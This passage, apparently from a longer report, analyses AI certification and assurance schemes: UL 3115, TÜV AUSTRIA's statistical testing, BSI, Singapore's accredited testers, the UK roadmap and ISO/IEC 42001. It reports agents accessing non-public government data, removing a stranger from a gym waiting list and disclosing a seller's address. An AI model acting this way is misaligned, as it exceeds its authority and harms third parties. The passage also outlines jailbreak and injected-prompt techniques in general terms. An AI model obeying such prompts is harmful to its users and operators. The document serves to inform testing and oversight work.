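UL Solutions replies that it has processes to "identify and manage any potential conflicts of interest" and to keep its assessments impartial. It does not describe those processes in the statement, so outsiders cannot judge them. The reply still has some merit, because some advice does little harm to impartiality, such as a course that explains UL 3115 to anyone who enrols. Helping a company design the controls that UL Solutions will later assess would be much worse, and ISO/IEC's rules for product certifiers forbid it. UL Solutions describes its AI advice in general terms, as help with understanding development processes, which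 could be either kind. "Remediation support" is also vague, and could mean explaining a failed requirement or helping to fix the product.

UL Solutions has a much clearer rule for medical devices. According to a notice on its website, it cannot provide consultancy to customers for whom it acts as a notified body under the EU's medical-device rules. It could adopt the same ban for UL 3115. A public promise never to advise on a product it certifies would be easier to check than an unspecified process.

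A committee standard would solve only part of the problem. UL Solutions would no longer control the requirements, but ULSE, its controlling shareholder, would run the committee. Committee members can have commercial interests too. When UL developed UL 4600, Koopman's company was selling tools and services for testing autonomous vehicles and validating their safety. But the manufacturers, insurers and regulators on the UL 4600 committee could vote against him, whereas a customer who objects to a requirement in UL 3115 has to raise it with the company that wrote it.

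## TÜV AUSTRIA, BSI and Singapore: testing the finished application

UL Solutions issued its first AI certificates after reviewing documents and watching demonstrations. TÜV AUSTRIA, the Austrian inspection and certification company, puts more weight on measurement. In *August 1, 2024* (2024), a statement for the day the European Union's AI Act came into force, the company warned against certifying high-risk AI on "paper audits" alone, because an assessor must also examine how the system performs. By then it had worked with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz for at least three years on how to do this. BSI and several firms in Singapore now also sell tests of finished AI applications, and governments have begun to ask how a buyer can tell a good tester from a bad one.

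### An audit catalogue written with academics

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) sets out the partners' first certification process and the audit catalogue behind it, which lists what an auditor should check. Five of the eight authors worked for TÜV AUSTRIA and three for the university's Institute for Machine Learning. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. Its four levels of criticality reflect how an application's decisions affect people, organisations and the environment.

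At first the partners covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning. Industry already used it heavily, and its problems are well defined, so an auditor can state exactly what counts as an error. The partners thought it would be some time before anyone could certify fully autonomous robots that share a workspace with people.

The academics' influence is probably clearest in the attention to mistakes that make a test score meaningless. An inexperienced developer may report how well a model does on the examples it learned from, which is like grading pupils on questions they have already seen answered. A subtler mistake involves rare cases. A developer with only 50 pictures of a cracked weld might copy each one ten times so that the model sees enough of them. If the developer then splits the pictures at random into a training set and a test set, copies of the same picture will end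 up in both, and the model can score well by remembering them. Winter and colleagues note that such errors are often hard to detect afterwards, which is a good reason for an auditor to check how the developer obtained a score before considering the score itself.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat these audits. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes the white paper as a summary of the framework and a reference point for certification. Readers can learn from the white paper which areas the auditors consider, but not whether two auditors would reach the same verdict.

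By September 2025, TÜV AUSTRIA had developed a more ambitious framework with the university, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI. It covers safety-critical uses in fields such as medicine, industry and transport (TÜV AUSTRIA, 2025). TÜV AUSTRIA said that typical faults in practice included data leaks, poorly defined domains of use and too little testing. Andreas Gruber, a managing director of TRUSTIFAI, claimed that the framework made transparent and reproducible certification possible "for the first time". The announcement gives no figures for how many systems the auditors have tested or how many have failed, which would be a better guide to how demanding the audits are.

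### Functional trustworthiness in three steps

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) illustrates the central idea with an imaginary kitchen knife that has learned to cut by practising on some apples, green broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife cannot cut one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen. Such gaps are typical of machine learning, though nobody expects them in an ordinary knife. A buyer would want to know how likely the knife is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The answer would probably be different for a commercial kitchen or a household in China.

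They use *functional trustworthiness* to mean the part of a system's trustworthiness that depends on the function it has learned. They want every certificate to be based on a defined domain of use, a minimum level of performance and a statistical test. They also want the law to require such tests, which would bring business to TÜV AUSTRIA, where Thomas Doms was in charge of AI services. But the argument is mathematical, and readers can check it themselves.

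The first step is to define the domain precisely enough to draw random samples from it. Nobody can write down the probability of every photograph a user might take, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of a procedure that would produce one random example at a time. For a medical system, the description would include the specification of the X-ray machine, how staff position the patients, and the patients' ethnicity. Engineers who know the field but did not build the system should all understand the description the same way.

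One of the paper's examples is an app that identifies mushrooms, probably for people who know little about them and may eat what it labels edible. Suppose its developer defines the domain as phone photographs, taken in Austria between August and October, of wild mushrooms that amateur pickers are thinking of eating. A tester could choose pickers at random, go out with them, and photograph the next mushroom each one reaches for. Pictures from a field guide would be a poor substitute, because the mushrooms in them are usually clean, well lit and typical of their species.

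The second step is to derive the minimum performance from the risk. Risk managers in ordinary engineering usually take the probability that a part will fail as given, but machine learning developers can set a target for the probability of failure and keep improving the model until it meets that target. If pickers send the app 2,000 photographs of deadly species a year, and the app may pass at most one of these as edible, its error rate on deadly mushrooms must be no higher than 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. An app that called every mushroom deadly would meet this limit, so the developer also needs a limit on how often the app rejects edible ones.

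Statistics cannot determine whether one such error a year is acceptable. Nessler and colleagues call setting the minimum "a most delicate task" and say it must follow from a risk analysis, but they do not explain who should make the final decision. The method is still better than an unexplained accuracy target, such as the 0.93 in York's pedestrian example, because a critic can see how the number was derived and dispute a specific step.

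The third step is to test the finished model on independent random samples from the domain. As with the third set of images in AMLAS, developers must not receive any information about the samples, even informally. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject a fixed set of test cases for certification. Once sales depend on passing a known test, parts of it may end up in the training data. A certifier could reduce this risk by keeping its test set secret, but a developer would still learn a little from the result of every attempt.

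They also object to rules that training data must be representative. A model does not give every training example equal weight, so a balanced training set doesn't guarantee a fair model. They think developers should be free to train with whatever data they like, and the tester should measure discrimination in the finished system. This is a persuasive argument about how to prove a system is fair, but an auditor who finds that the training data contains no dark-skinned patients has still learned where to look for errors.

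### How many tests are enough

The calculation for a laboratory that sees no dangerous answer in 1,000 questions works for any number of tests. With the same 5% cut-off, the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with a clean run of *n* independent random tests satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

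With 300 clean tests, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 tests would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the application has a 95% chance of being safe. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the tester needs about three million clean tests.

A test can also allow for some failures, but then it has to be longer:

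| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million | 6.3 million |

The tester has to choose the row and the column before starting. Otherwise a developer whose application fails the test can ask for a fresh set of samples without fixing anything. An application that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. A certificate means much less if the certifier does not disclose earlier failed attempts.

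Good products also often fail short tests. An application with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, will pass 300 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. Its developer would do better to pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

For the mushroom app, the limit of 1 in 2,000 requires about 6,000 tests on deadly mushrooms without an error. Only one in 50 of the photographs that users send shows a deadly species, so a tester drawing at random from all of them would need about 300,000. Sampling the deadly species separately takes much less work. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more samples from critical regions like this, provided that they adjust the calculation and can justify the change mathematically. They admit that the effort may still be very large, and regard it as unavoidable for many applications.

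An overall result can hide a group the tester has hardly examined. If 2% of a medical system's patients have a rare condition, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if the system gets all six right, its failure rate for such patients could be as high as 39%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of ten groups takes about 3,000 tests, 300 per group.

### When the result no longer holds

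All these figures apply only to the domain from which the tester drew the samples. Suppose the mushroom app meets its limit exactly in Austria, but a tenth of the deadly mushrooms people photograph with it are in a country with different species, where the app labels 20% of them edible. The overall error rate on deadly mushrooms is then 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, which is 40 times the limit. The Austrian test was correct, and further Austrian samples would not have revealed the problem. Nessler and colleagues call such gaps between data and real use an unsolved problem for certification. A developer can try to make the app recognise unfamiliar mushrooms and decline to answer, but somebody would have to test that feature too.

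Chatbots pose a different problem because many people try to trick them, while nobody has much reason to trick a mushroom app. Nessler and colleagues think a tester can sample the typical first messages people send to a chatbot and certify how it responds to them. But after the first message, a determined user will rephrase a refused request as fiction, or ask what some other person would say, until one version works. Random sampling will almost never include that version, so a chatbot could pass three million ordinary tests and still give a harmful answer every time someone uses the right trick. That person can also share the trick with others.

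To avoid this problem, Nessler and colleagues suggest that the law could forbid only *unwanted* unethical output. A chatbot would fail if it abused a user who had asked for a recipe, but not if the user had worked hard to provoke the abuse. A tester could check this statistically. They also argue that broader restrictions make chatbots less creative and amount to censorship. Their proposal protects users from a chatbot but does little for third parties, such as the victims of a fraud that a user planned with its help. An assessor testing for that risk needs people to attack the system deliberately, as the contestants at DEF CON did.

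A result can also expire when the system changes. Nessler and colleagues distinguish *locked* systems, which stay the same after assessment; *updated* systems, which people revise regularly; and *adaptive* systems, which keep changing by themselves. They designed their method for locked systems. They think it could be adapted for a small number of controlled updates, after which the tester should start again. They do not believe anyone can test an adaptive system in advance.

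A simple bound may help with small updates. If an update changes 1% of the application's answers, the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point, because the other 99% are unchanged. A tester can measure the share of changed answers without knowing which answers are right, by giving both versions the same new inputs. That share would be a more informative threshold for retesting than a contract that requires notice of every change. But the method works badly for chatbots, which may word the same answer differently each time, and for applications that need a very low failure rate. Repeating the full test for every update is expensive, since a developer with weekly updates would need 15,600 new samples a year to support even the claim of "below 1%".

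### BSI's tests of products and of risk management

Testing the whole application matters particularly when a company builds a product on another developer's language model. A model that behaves well in one product may behave badly in another because the company that built the second product wrote poor instructions or connected the model to outdated documents. At DEF CON, some of the jailbreaks worked only because of how the organisers had connected OLMo to its filter. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, says evaluators should examine deployed systems as well as models.

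On 14 October 2026, BSI announced an assessment of this kind. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the assessment covers chatbots, summarisation tools and systems that look up documents before they answer. BSI can measure the quality of summaries and whether answers are correct, factually consistent, relevant and free of toxic language.

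An application can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. Suppose a shop's chatbot finds last year's refund policy and repeats it to a customer. The answer is consistent with the document, but the information is wrong. A tester who measured only consistency would miss the error, as would one who examined only the language model, without the shop's documents.

The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. It can use the evaluation to decide whether to release the product, or show the evaluation to buyers. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* promises tests against "defined, measurable criteria" but does not give a pass mark, the number of tests or how they are chosen. BSI may agree these with each customer. A buyer doesn't need a pass mark if the evaluation includes the number of tests, how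 BSI chose them and how many failed, because the buyer can then use the rule of three to check the results against its own limit.

The buyer should also ask who or what graded the answers. If the grader overlooks one toxic answer in five, 300 apparently clean tests support a limit of about 1.25% instead of 1%. That is a small loss, but a grader that consistently missed one type of abuse, such as abuse in a language it handled poorly, would be a far more serious problem, because more tests would not correct for this.

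*AI Risk Management Assessment* describes BSI's second new service for ordinary products, in which assessors evaluate how effectively a developer identifies, controls and manages the risks of one specific product, model, module or system. They use a published framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and another, ISO/IEC 23894, from the international standards organisations. BSI again publishes no threshold for passing. It aims the service at products that do not legally need an outside assessment, and passing cannot replace an assessment that the law requires. A third scheme, still a pilot, covers high-risk biometric systems under the AI Act.

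A developer that passes the risk assessment receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to use the BSI Mark of Trust. Biometric Update mentions no certificate or mark for the performance test, so the risk assessment brings the more visible reward. Good risk management should eventually reduce failures, but a buyer who wants to know the failure rate needs the performance test.

BSI supports its case for these services with a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The survey suggests that certificates help to sell products, but it doesn't show whether certified products fail less often.

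*Closing the AI Trust Gap* also calls for standardised results so that buyers can rank systems. This partly conflicts with the Linz approach, in which every application has its own domain and limit. If a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits has a failure rate of 0.5% and one that explains medicines has a rate of 1%, buyers cannot tell from those figures which developer did better work. They can compare products fairly only if the testers sample from the same domain, which is practical for chatbots that handle parking permits for different cities, for example. The paper also calls for evaluators to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, which will be hard for a firm that sells tests to developers.

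### Singapore's accredited testers

Singapore's government has focused on the firms that do the testing. On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the state's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs it. According to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), Teo said the scheme was meant to set standards and maintain a certain level of confidence in the testers.

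The programme is for firms that offer a testing service for generative AI applications, not for those that only sell testing software. Under the criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, an applicant must show:

- technical competence in the specific tests it claims to perform
- a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore
- sound finances
- enough staff and capacity to do the work
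- a declared range of services that matches what it can actually do

The commitment to Singapore is industrial policy and is unrelated to competence. The published criteria do not mention impartiality, which accreditation normally covers, so a firm could meet all of them and still depend on one AI developer for most of its income.

To judge technical competence, assessors compare the firm's methods with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the kit sets out five key risks, the types of test to use for each, and how to interpret the results. Testers commonly try to make a chatbot write malicious software, reveal confidential information or give dangerous advice. They may write prompts that get it to ignore its instructions, hide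 such prompts in an uploaded file, or pretend to be an administrator.

Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told the newspaper that many testers only run public test sets or generic jailbreaks against a client's system. He considers this a useful start but not enough, because a proper test has to reflect the application's purpose, its data and the tools it can use. Leung sells such tests, but he is right for the reasons Nessler and colleagues give. A public test set samples a different domain from the client's, and its questions may already be in the model's training data.

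Applicants pay no fee for accreditation, whereas certifiers usually pay the bodies that accredit them, so the foundation loses no income if it rejects a weak firm. But it has other reasons to be lenient, because it also wants to build up the industry and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. The firms also still sell their testing services to the companies whose systems they examine.

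The foundation had planned to open the programme by the end of September. It named the first accredited firms on 14 October 2026, the same day as BSI's announcement. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had expressed interest in May, as had Ernst & Young and the testing company Advai. AsiaOne does not report how many firms applied or whether the foundation rejected any, so it is too early to tell how strict the assessment is.

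Accreditation lasts for 12 months and covers only the kinds of test the foundation has assessed the firm for. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Each test covers an agreed list of risks at one point in time, so it leaves out later updates, new risks, and problems that arise when a customer connects the system to other software. The customer is still responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

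On the same day, IMDA published a second starter kit, for testing *AI agents*, which use tools and carry out tasks for a user. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit followed accounts of agents acting in unintended ways. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave three examples. One experimental agent accessed non-public information in an Australian government system, and another exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. A third, handling an online sale, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller.

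In the gym and sale cases, a tester who looked only at the outcome might have recorded a success, because the agent had advanced its user's task. The kit therefore directs testers to examine what the agent does throughout a task, including the tools it uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Testers identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting.

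Good results are also harder to achieve on long tasks. If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 1% chance of doing something improper at each, about 18% of its tasks will include at least one improper action, assuming the errors are unrelated. A low failure rate per step can therefore mean a much higher rate per task. An agent built on a locked model can also do things its developers didn't foresee if it has access to other people's computers. These examples count against a 2023 claim by Nessler and colleagues that catastrophic scenarios concern only systems that keep optimising themselves.

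Singapore and CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, both have schemes for testers. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST has opened an accreditation for firms that test the security of systems built on language models. The accreditation covers attacks such as hidden instructions and manipulated document searches, which conventional security testers may never have encountered.

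### The British roadmap

Britain considered accrediting testers a year earlier and decided to wait. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, services that measure and communicate whether AI systems are trustworthy. These companies contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed an estimated 12,500 people. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

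The department names four obstacles to a good market in independent assurance:

- **Quality.** Buyers cannot easily tell whether a service is any good. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no issuer had accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm.
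- **Skills.** Assurance firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and standards, and nobody has settled which combination of skills the work requires.
- **Access to information.** AI companies may refuse to show assessors their training data, models or internal procedures, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because they do not know what an assessor needs.
- **Innovation.** Testers need new methods as AI advances, but there are few places for them to work on these with developers, and weak commercial reasons to pay for the research.

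The lack of access is especially damaging for the Linz method, because assessors need to know how a company uses its system to define the domain, and what was in the training data to rule out that it included the test cases. The department suggests secure computing environments where assessors could examine a system without taking anything away. The government's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

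The department considered three ways to raise quality. The government could certify or register individual professionals, certify assurance processes such as bias audits, or accredit assurance firms. The department excluded certification of AI products from its scope. It thought the market was "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from certified processes or accredited firms. It preferred to develop a profession, but said it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body and professional standard immediately.

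It argued mainly that certifying processes could suggest agreement on the best way to test AI when there was none. Certification could also discourage firms from improving their methods, and small firms might not be able to afford it. In cybersecurity, approval under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average. The department also found that general requirements for accrediting firms would be difficult to write because the firms' services differed so much.

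Singapore has partly answered this last objection by accrediting each firm only for particular tests. It has done less about the shortage of agreed methods, since its own starter kits supply the guidelines. Examiners could check a tester without first settling every method by giving it an application with known faults and counting how many it finds. DSRI and Ai2 planted false claims in OLMo's model card in much the same way. Such a check would show whether a firm can find the faults the examiners thought of, which a review of its procedures cannot show.

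The British government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to encourage new methods, particularly for the risks of highly capable AI. The fund is equal to about 1% of what the AI assurance market contributes to the economy each year, and its first round was due to open in spring 2026. An earlier competition gave more than £500,000 to four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias.

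The roadmap's other main promise was a consortium to develop the profession. The consortium formed in June 2026, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium has to write a code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, and raise the standing of assurance services. BCS has an interest in the outcome because it is a professional body and had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered.

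techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) explains that techUK, which represents technology companies, leads the consortium's Industry Advisory Group and speaks for the firms that build, buy and deploy AI. These firms know what information they hold and what it would cost to share it, so the consortium needs them when it works out what assessors should be allowed to see. They are also the firms that assessors will examine, and some of them will prefer to show as little as possible.

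## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. Auditors who apply it examine the organisation behind an AI application and need not test the application itself, whereas the firms that Singapore accredits test finished applications. The auditors ask who is responsible for AI, how the organisation looks for risks, and whether staff follow its written procedures. Companies have bought similar certificates for decades, for quality management under ISO 9001 and environmental management under ISO 14001, and researchers have studied whether certified companies do better.

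### What the standard requires

AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) dates the standard's draft to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its publication to 18 December 2023. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so a frontier model developer and a dentist who drafts letters with a chatbot can apply for the same certificate.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), which adopts the international text unchanged, sets out what an applicant must do. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover and records this scope. Its top managers adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide the necessary staff and money. The organisation then sets objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable", and decides who will meet them and by when.

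The core of the standard is risk management. The organisation writes criteria for which risks are acceptable. It estimates how likely each risk is and how it would affect the organisation, individuals and society, then compares the results with the criteria. To reduce the risks, it chooses *controls*, which can be any measure that changes a risk, from a rule about who approves a release to monitoring software.

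An annex lists controls to consider. Mohandas, writing for the professional organisation Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. None is compulsory, but the organisation must compare its own choices with the list and produce a *statement of applicability*, which gives a reason for every control it includes or leaves out. A risk assessment that found a control unnecessary can be a valid reason for leaving it out. Managers must also formally accept any remaining risk. The organisation then audits itself, reviews the results, and corrects both the failures it finds and their causes.

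The organisation writes its own risk criteria, subject to the law and its other obligations. A developer that tolerates one dangerous answer per 1,000 test questions can be certified, and so can one that tolerates only one per 100,000. Unlike the author of a safety case, neither has to argue that its limit makes a particular system safe enough for a particular use.

### One impact assessment, from policy to audit

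The standard requires an *AI system impact assessment*, a documented process for identifying how a system may affect people and society. Suppose a company sells software that ranks people applying to rent a flat. In its AI policy, the company promises to assess each product's effects on people before release. A written procedure makes the product manager responsible for the assessment, provides a form for it and requires a second manager's approval.

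The product manager fills in the form for the new version. The intended use is to help letting agents decide whom to invite to a viewing. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as an agent rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The software may rank recent immigrants low because they have short credit histories. According to Thamer James' *ISO 42001 documentation of AI impact assessments* (2025), a short commercial guide, the record should also cover likely points of failure and their remedies, human intervention, monitoring, and the skills the developers need. A company that wants more help can use a separate international standard on impact assessment, which BSI issued in Britain as *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025).

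The company could leave out one of the annex's controls on impact assessment if it gave a reason, but it would still have to carry out an assessment because the main text of the standard requires one.

An auditor begins with the policy and the procedure, then asks for a list of the company's products and picks several. For each, the auditor can check whether someone completed the form before the release date and whether the second manager approved it. The standard requires the company to consider the results in its risk assessment, so the problem with credit histories should appear there too. If the company decided to warn agents against relying on the score alone, the auditor can ask to see the warning.

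The auditor has less power over the conclusion. If staff rate the disadvantage to immigrants as "low" on the form, the auditor can ask how they arrived at that rating, since risk assessments under the standard should give consistent and valid results. But the auditor doesn't have to put 1,000 applications through the software to measure the disadvantage.

Sampling also lets some failures through. Suppose four of the company's 40 products lack a proper assessment, and the auditor picks six products at random. The auditor will miss all four about half the time. The rules for certifiers require the audit report to carry a disclaimer that the auditors saw only a sample.

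### Two stages, then a visit every year

The audit procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, has combined the two in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system on paper and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them at work and examine records to check whether the company has put the system into practice and "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They classify each failure as major or minor. The company must correct any major failures before it can be certified, but it needs only a satisfactory plan for correcting minor ones.

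The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once in each calendar year between full audits, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. They look at complaints, changes, earlier failures and the company's internal audits, but need not cover the whole system again. A full renewal audit follows in the third year.

For most visits, the certifier agrees the dates with the company in advance. The company can object to an individual auditor, and a guide normally accompanies each auditor on site. Certifiers may come at short notice to investigate a complaint or a change. UL Solutions' inspectors, by contrast, normally visit appliance factories unannounced.

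A company must promptly report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. NABCB's checklist gives examples such as a new owner, the departure of key technical staff and major changes to processes, but does not mention a new model. A developer could release a much more capable model in February under its existing procedures, and the auditors might not discuss it until November. UL Solutions' contract for this type of certificate is stricter and requires notice before deployment.

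### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of the certifiers

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses two weaknesses of commercial auditing: auditors may not understand the subject, and they may sell advice to the clients they audit.

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience with AI systems. Each must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and the methods behind it, including machine learning. The team leader normally needs experience gained under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so information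 security audits can count instead for up to two years.

These are sensible minimums for a company that uses a chatbot to sort its post, but one year's experience is very little for judging how a frontier developer looks for dangerous abilities in a new model. The team can bring in technical experts to advise it, although the standard does not require this for the most capable models.

The rules on advice are stricter than the general ones. A certifier may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consultancy on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". Auditors may point out a weakness but may not recommend a specific solution.

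ISO/IEC 42006 also has a binding annex on how long an audit must take, which makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits. Before an audit, the company must declare any information it will withhold, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that information, the audit cannot go ahead until they get access. This gives them some leverage over a secretive developer, but the certifier loses the fee if it insists and the developer goes elsewhere.

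NABCB starts its check of certifiers with their manuals. Applicants note where their manuals deal with each clause, and the board's assessors mark "Yes" or "No" beside it. Assessors from an accreditation body can also watch a certifier conduct an audit, and they should learn more about its competence from that than from the manual.

### Which AI developers hold the certificate

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. The announcement describes the scope only as "our AI management system". Anthropic's support site lists the certificate in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and sends users of the consumer products to another page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing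 for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 from October 2025 but gives no scope. Customers who want to know whether the certificate covers the training of new models can check the certificate itself, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center.

It is easier to tell what Microsoft's certificates cover. Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft announced it in March 2025 or earlier. Mastermind issued another for Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot, according to Microsoft's Azure site. Microsoft also makes the audit report for 365 Copilot available on its Service Trust Portal. This is unusually open, since a certifier must keep most of what it learns confidential.

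OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's product audits. The list covers security and privacy, so OpenAI may still hold a certificate. Not having one would not show that its models are less safe than Anthropic's.

Schellman certified Anthropic six months before ISO/IEC 42006 introduced specific requirements for AI auditors, and Mastermind's certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot also predates them. The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 already applied. Schellman's *ISO business policy* commits it to those rules and describes an independent committee that safeguards its impartiality. Later audits of Anthropic and Microsoft could be more demanding than the first ones.

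### What the certificate claims about a model

ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how safe a model must be. An auditor could still look at test results, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether a company has achieved the objectives of its management system. If a developer's objective is to keep dangerous answers below one in 10,000, the auditor has to ask for evidence that it has done so. But if the objective is to complete an impact assessment for every product, the completed forms are sufficient evidence. Outsiders can't tell which kind of objective a certified company has chosen unless the company publishes its objectives.

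For this reason, the rules forbid a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product or implying that the product is certified. The certificate must state that it does not authorise such labelling. A phrase like "certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot" is easy to misread, because the product's name only shows the scope of the management system that Mastermind audited.

Anthropic described its certificate as "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, which is a reasonable summary of what an auditor examines. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's main elements. Anthropic does this testing itself, so the certificate does not show that Schellman verified the models' behaviour.

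If a certified developer tests a model's hacking skills and somebody configures the test wrongly, the model could break into a real company's computers. This would not contradict the certificate, which means only that, on the evidence of a sample, the developer's management system met the standard within a stated scope. If that scope covers only products on sale, it might not include internal experiments.

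The break-in would not show that the auditors had been wrong, either. The developer might have failed to meet the standard by ignoring its own procedure for approving tests, or it might have followed a sensible procedure and overlooked one setting. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an audit team is expected to be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the responsible part of the management system. A certifier must suspend a certificate if the management system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid, but the certifier will not normally reveal what its auditors found.

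A certificate does not prove that a company has obeyed the law. Under the rules, the audit is not a legal compliance audit, although auditors must know the laws that apply to AI. Europe has also adopted the standard, and *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026) is the Slovenian edition, but the EU's AI Act relies on a separate quality-management standard.

### Do certified organisations perform better?

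ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a good study of its effects, but economists and political scientists have studied its predecessors. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

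Certification may explain little of the adopters' impressive survival and growth. A company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for a certificate than one close to bankruptcy. Levine and Toffel chose comparison companies that resembled the adopters on paper, but this cannot fully account for better managers or a large new customer who insisted on certification. The results on injuries are more relevant to AI safety but much weaker.

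The environmental evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 facilities in the United States and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Facilities chose whether to join, and the study tried to correct for this by also modelling which ones would. The correction is only as good as that model, but the study at least measured an outcome that the certifiers did not judge themselves.

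Certified companies can look much safer than others simply because well-run companies are more likely to seek certification. Suppose 100 well-run companies have two accidents a year each and 100 badly run ones have six. Thirty of the well-run companies and ten of the badly run ones buy a certificate, which changes nothing about how they work. The certified companies will average three accidents a year and the others 4.25, so the certified group will look about 29% safer.

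A buyer could still use such a certificate to find a safer supplier. But if the government required all 200 companies to have one, the number of accidents would stay the same and buyers could no longer use the certificate to tell which suppliers are safer.

To study ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, researchers would need a record of incidents at certified and uncertified companies that does not depend on what companies choose to disclose. The AI Incident Database is not such a record, because it draws on news coverage, most of which goes to large developers.

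### Paper compliance and stable processes

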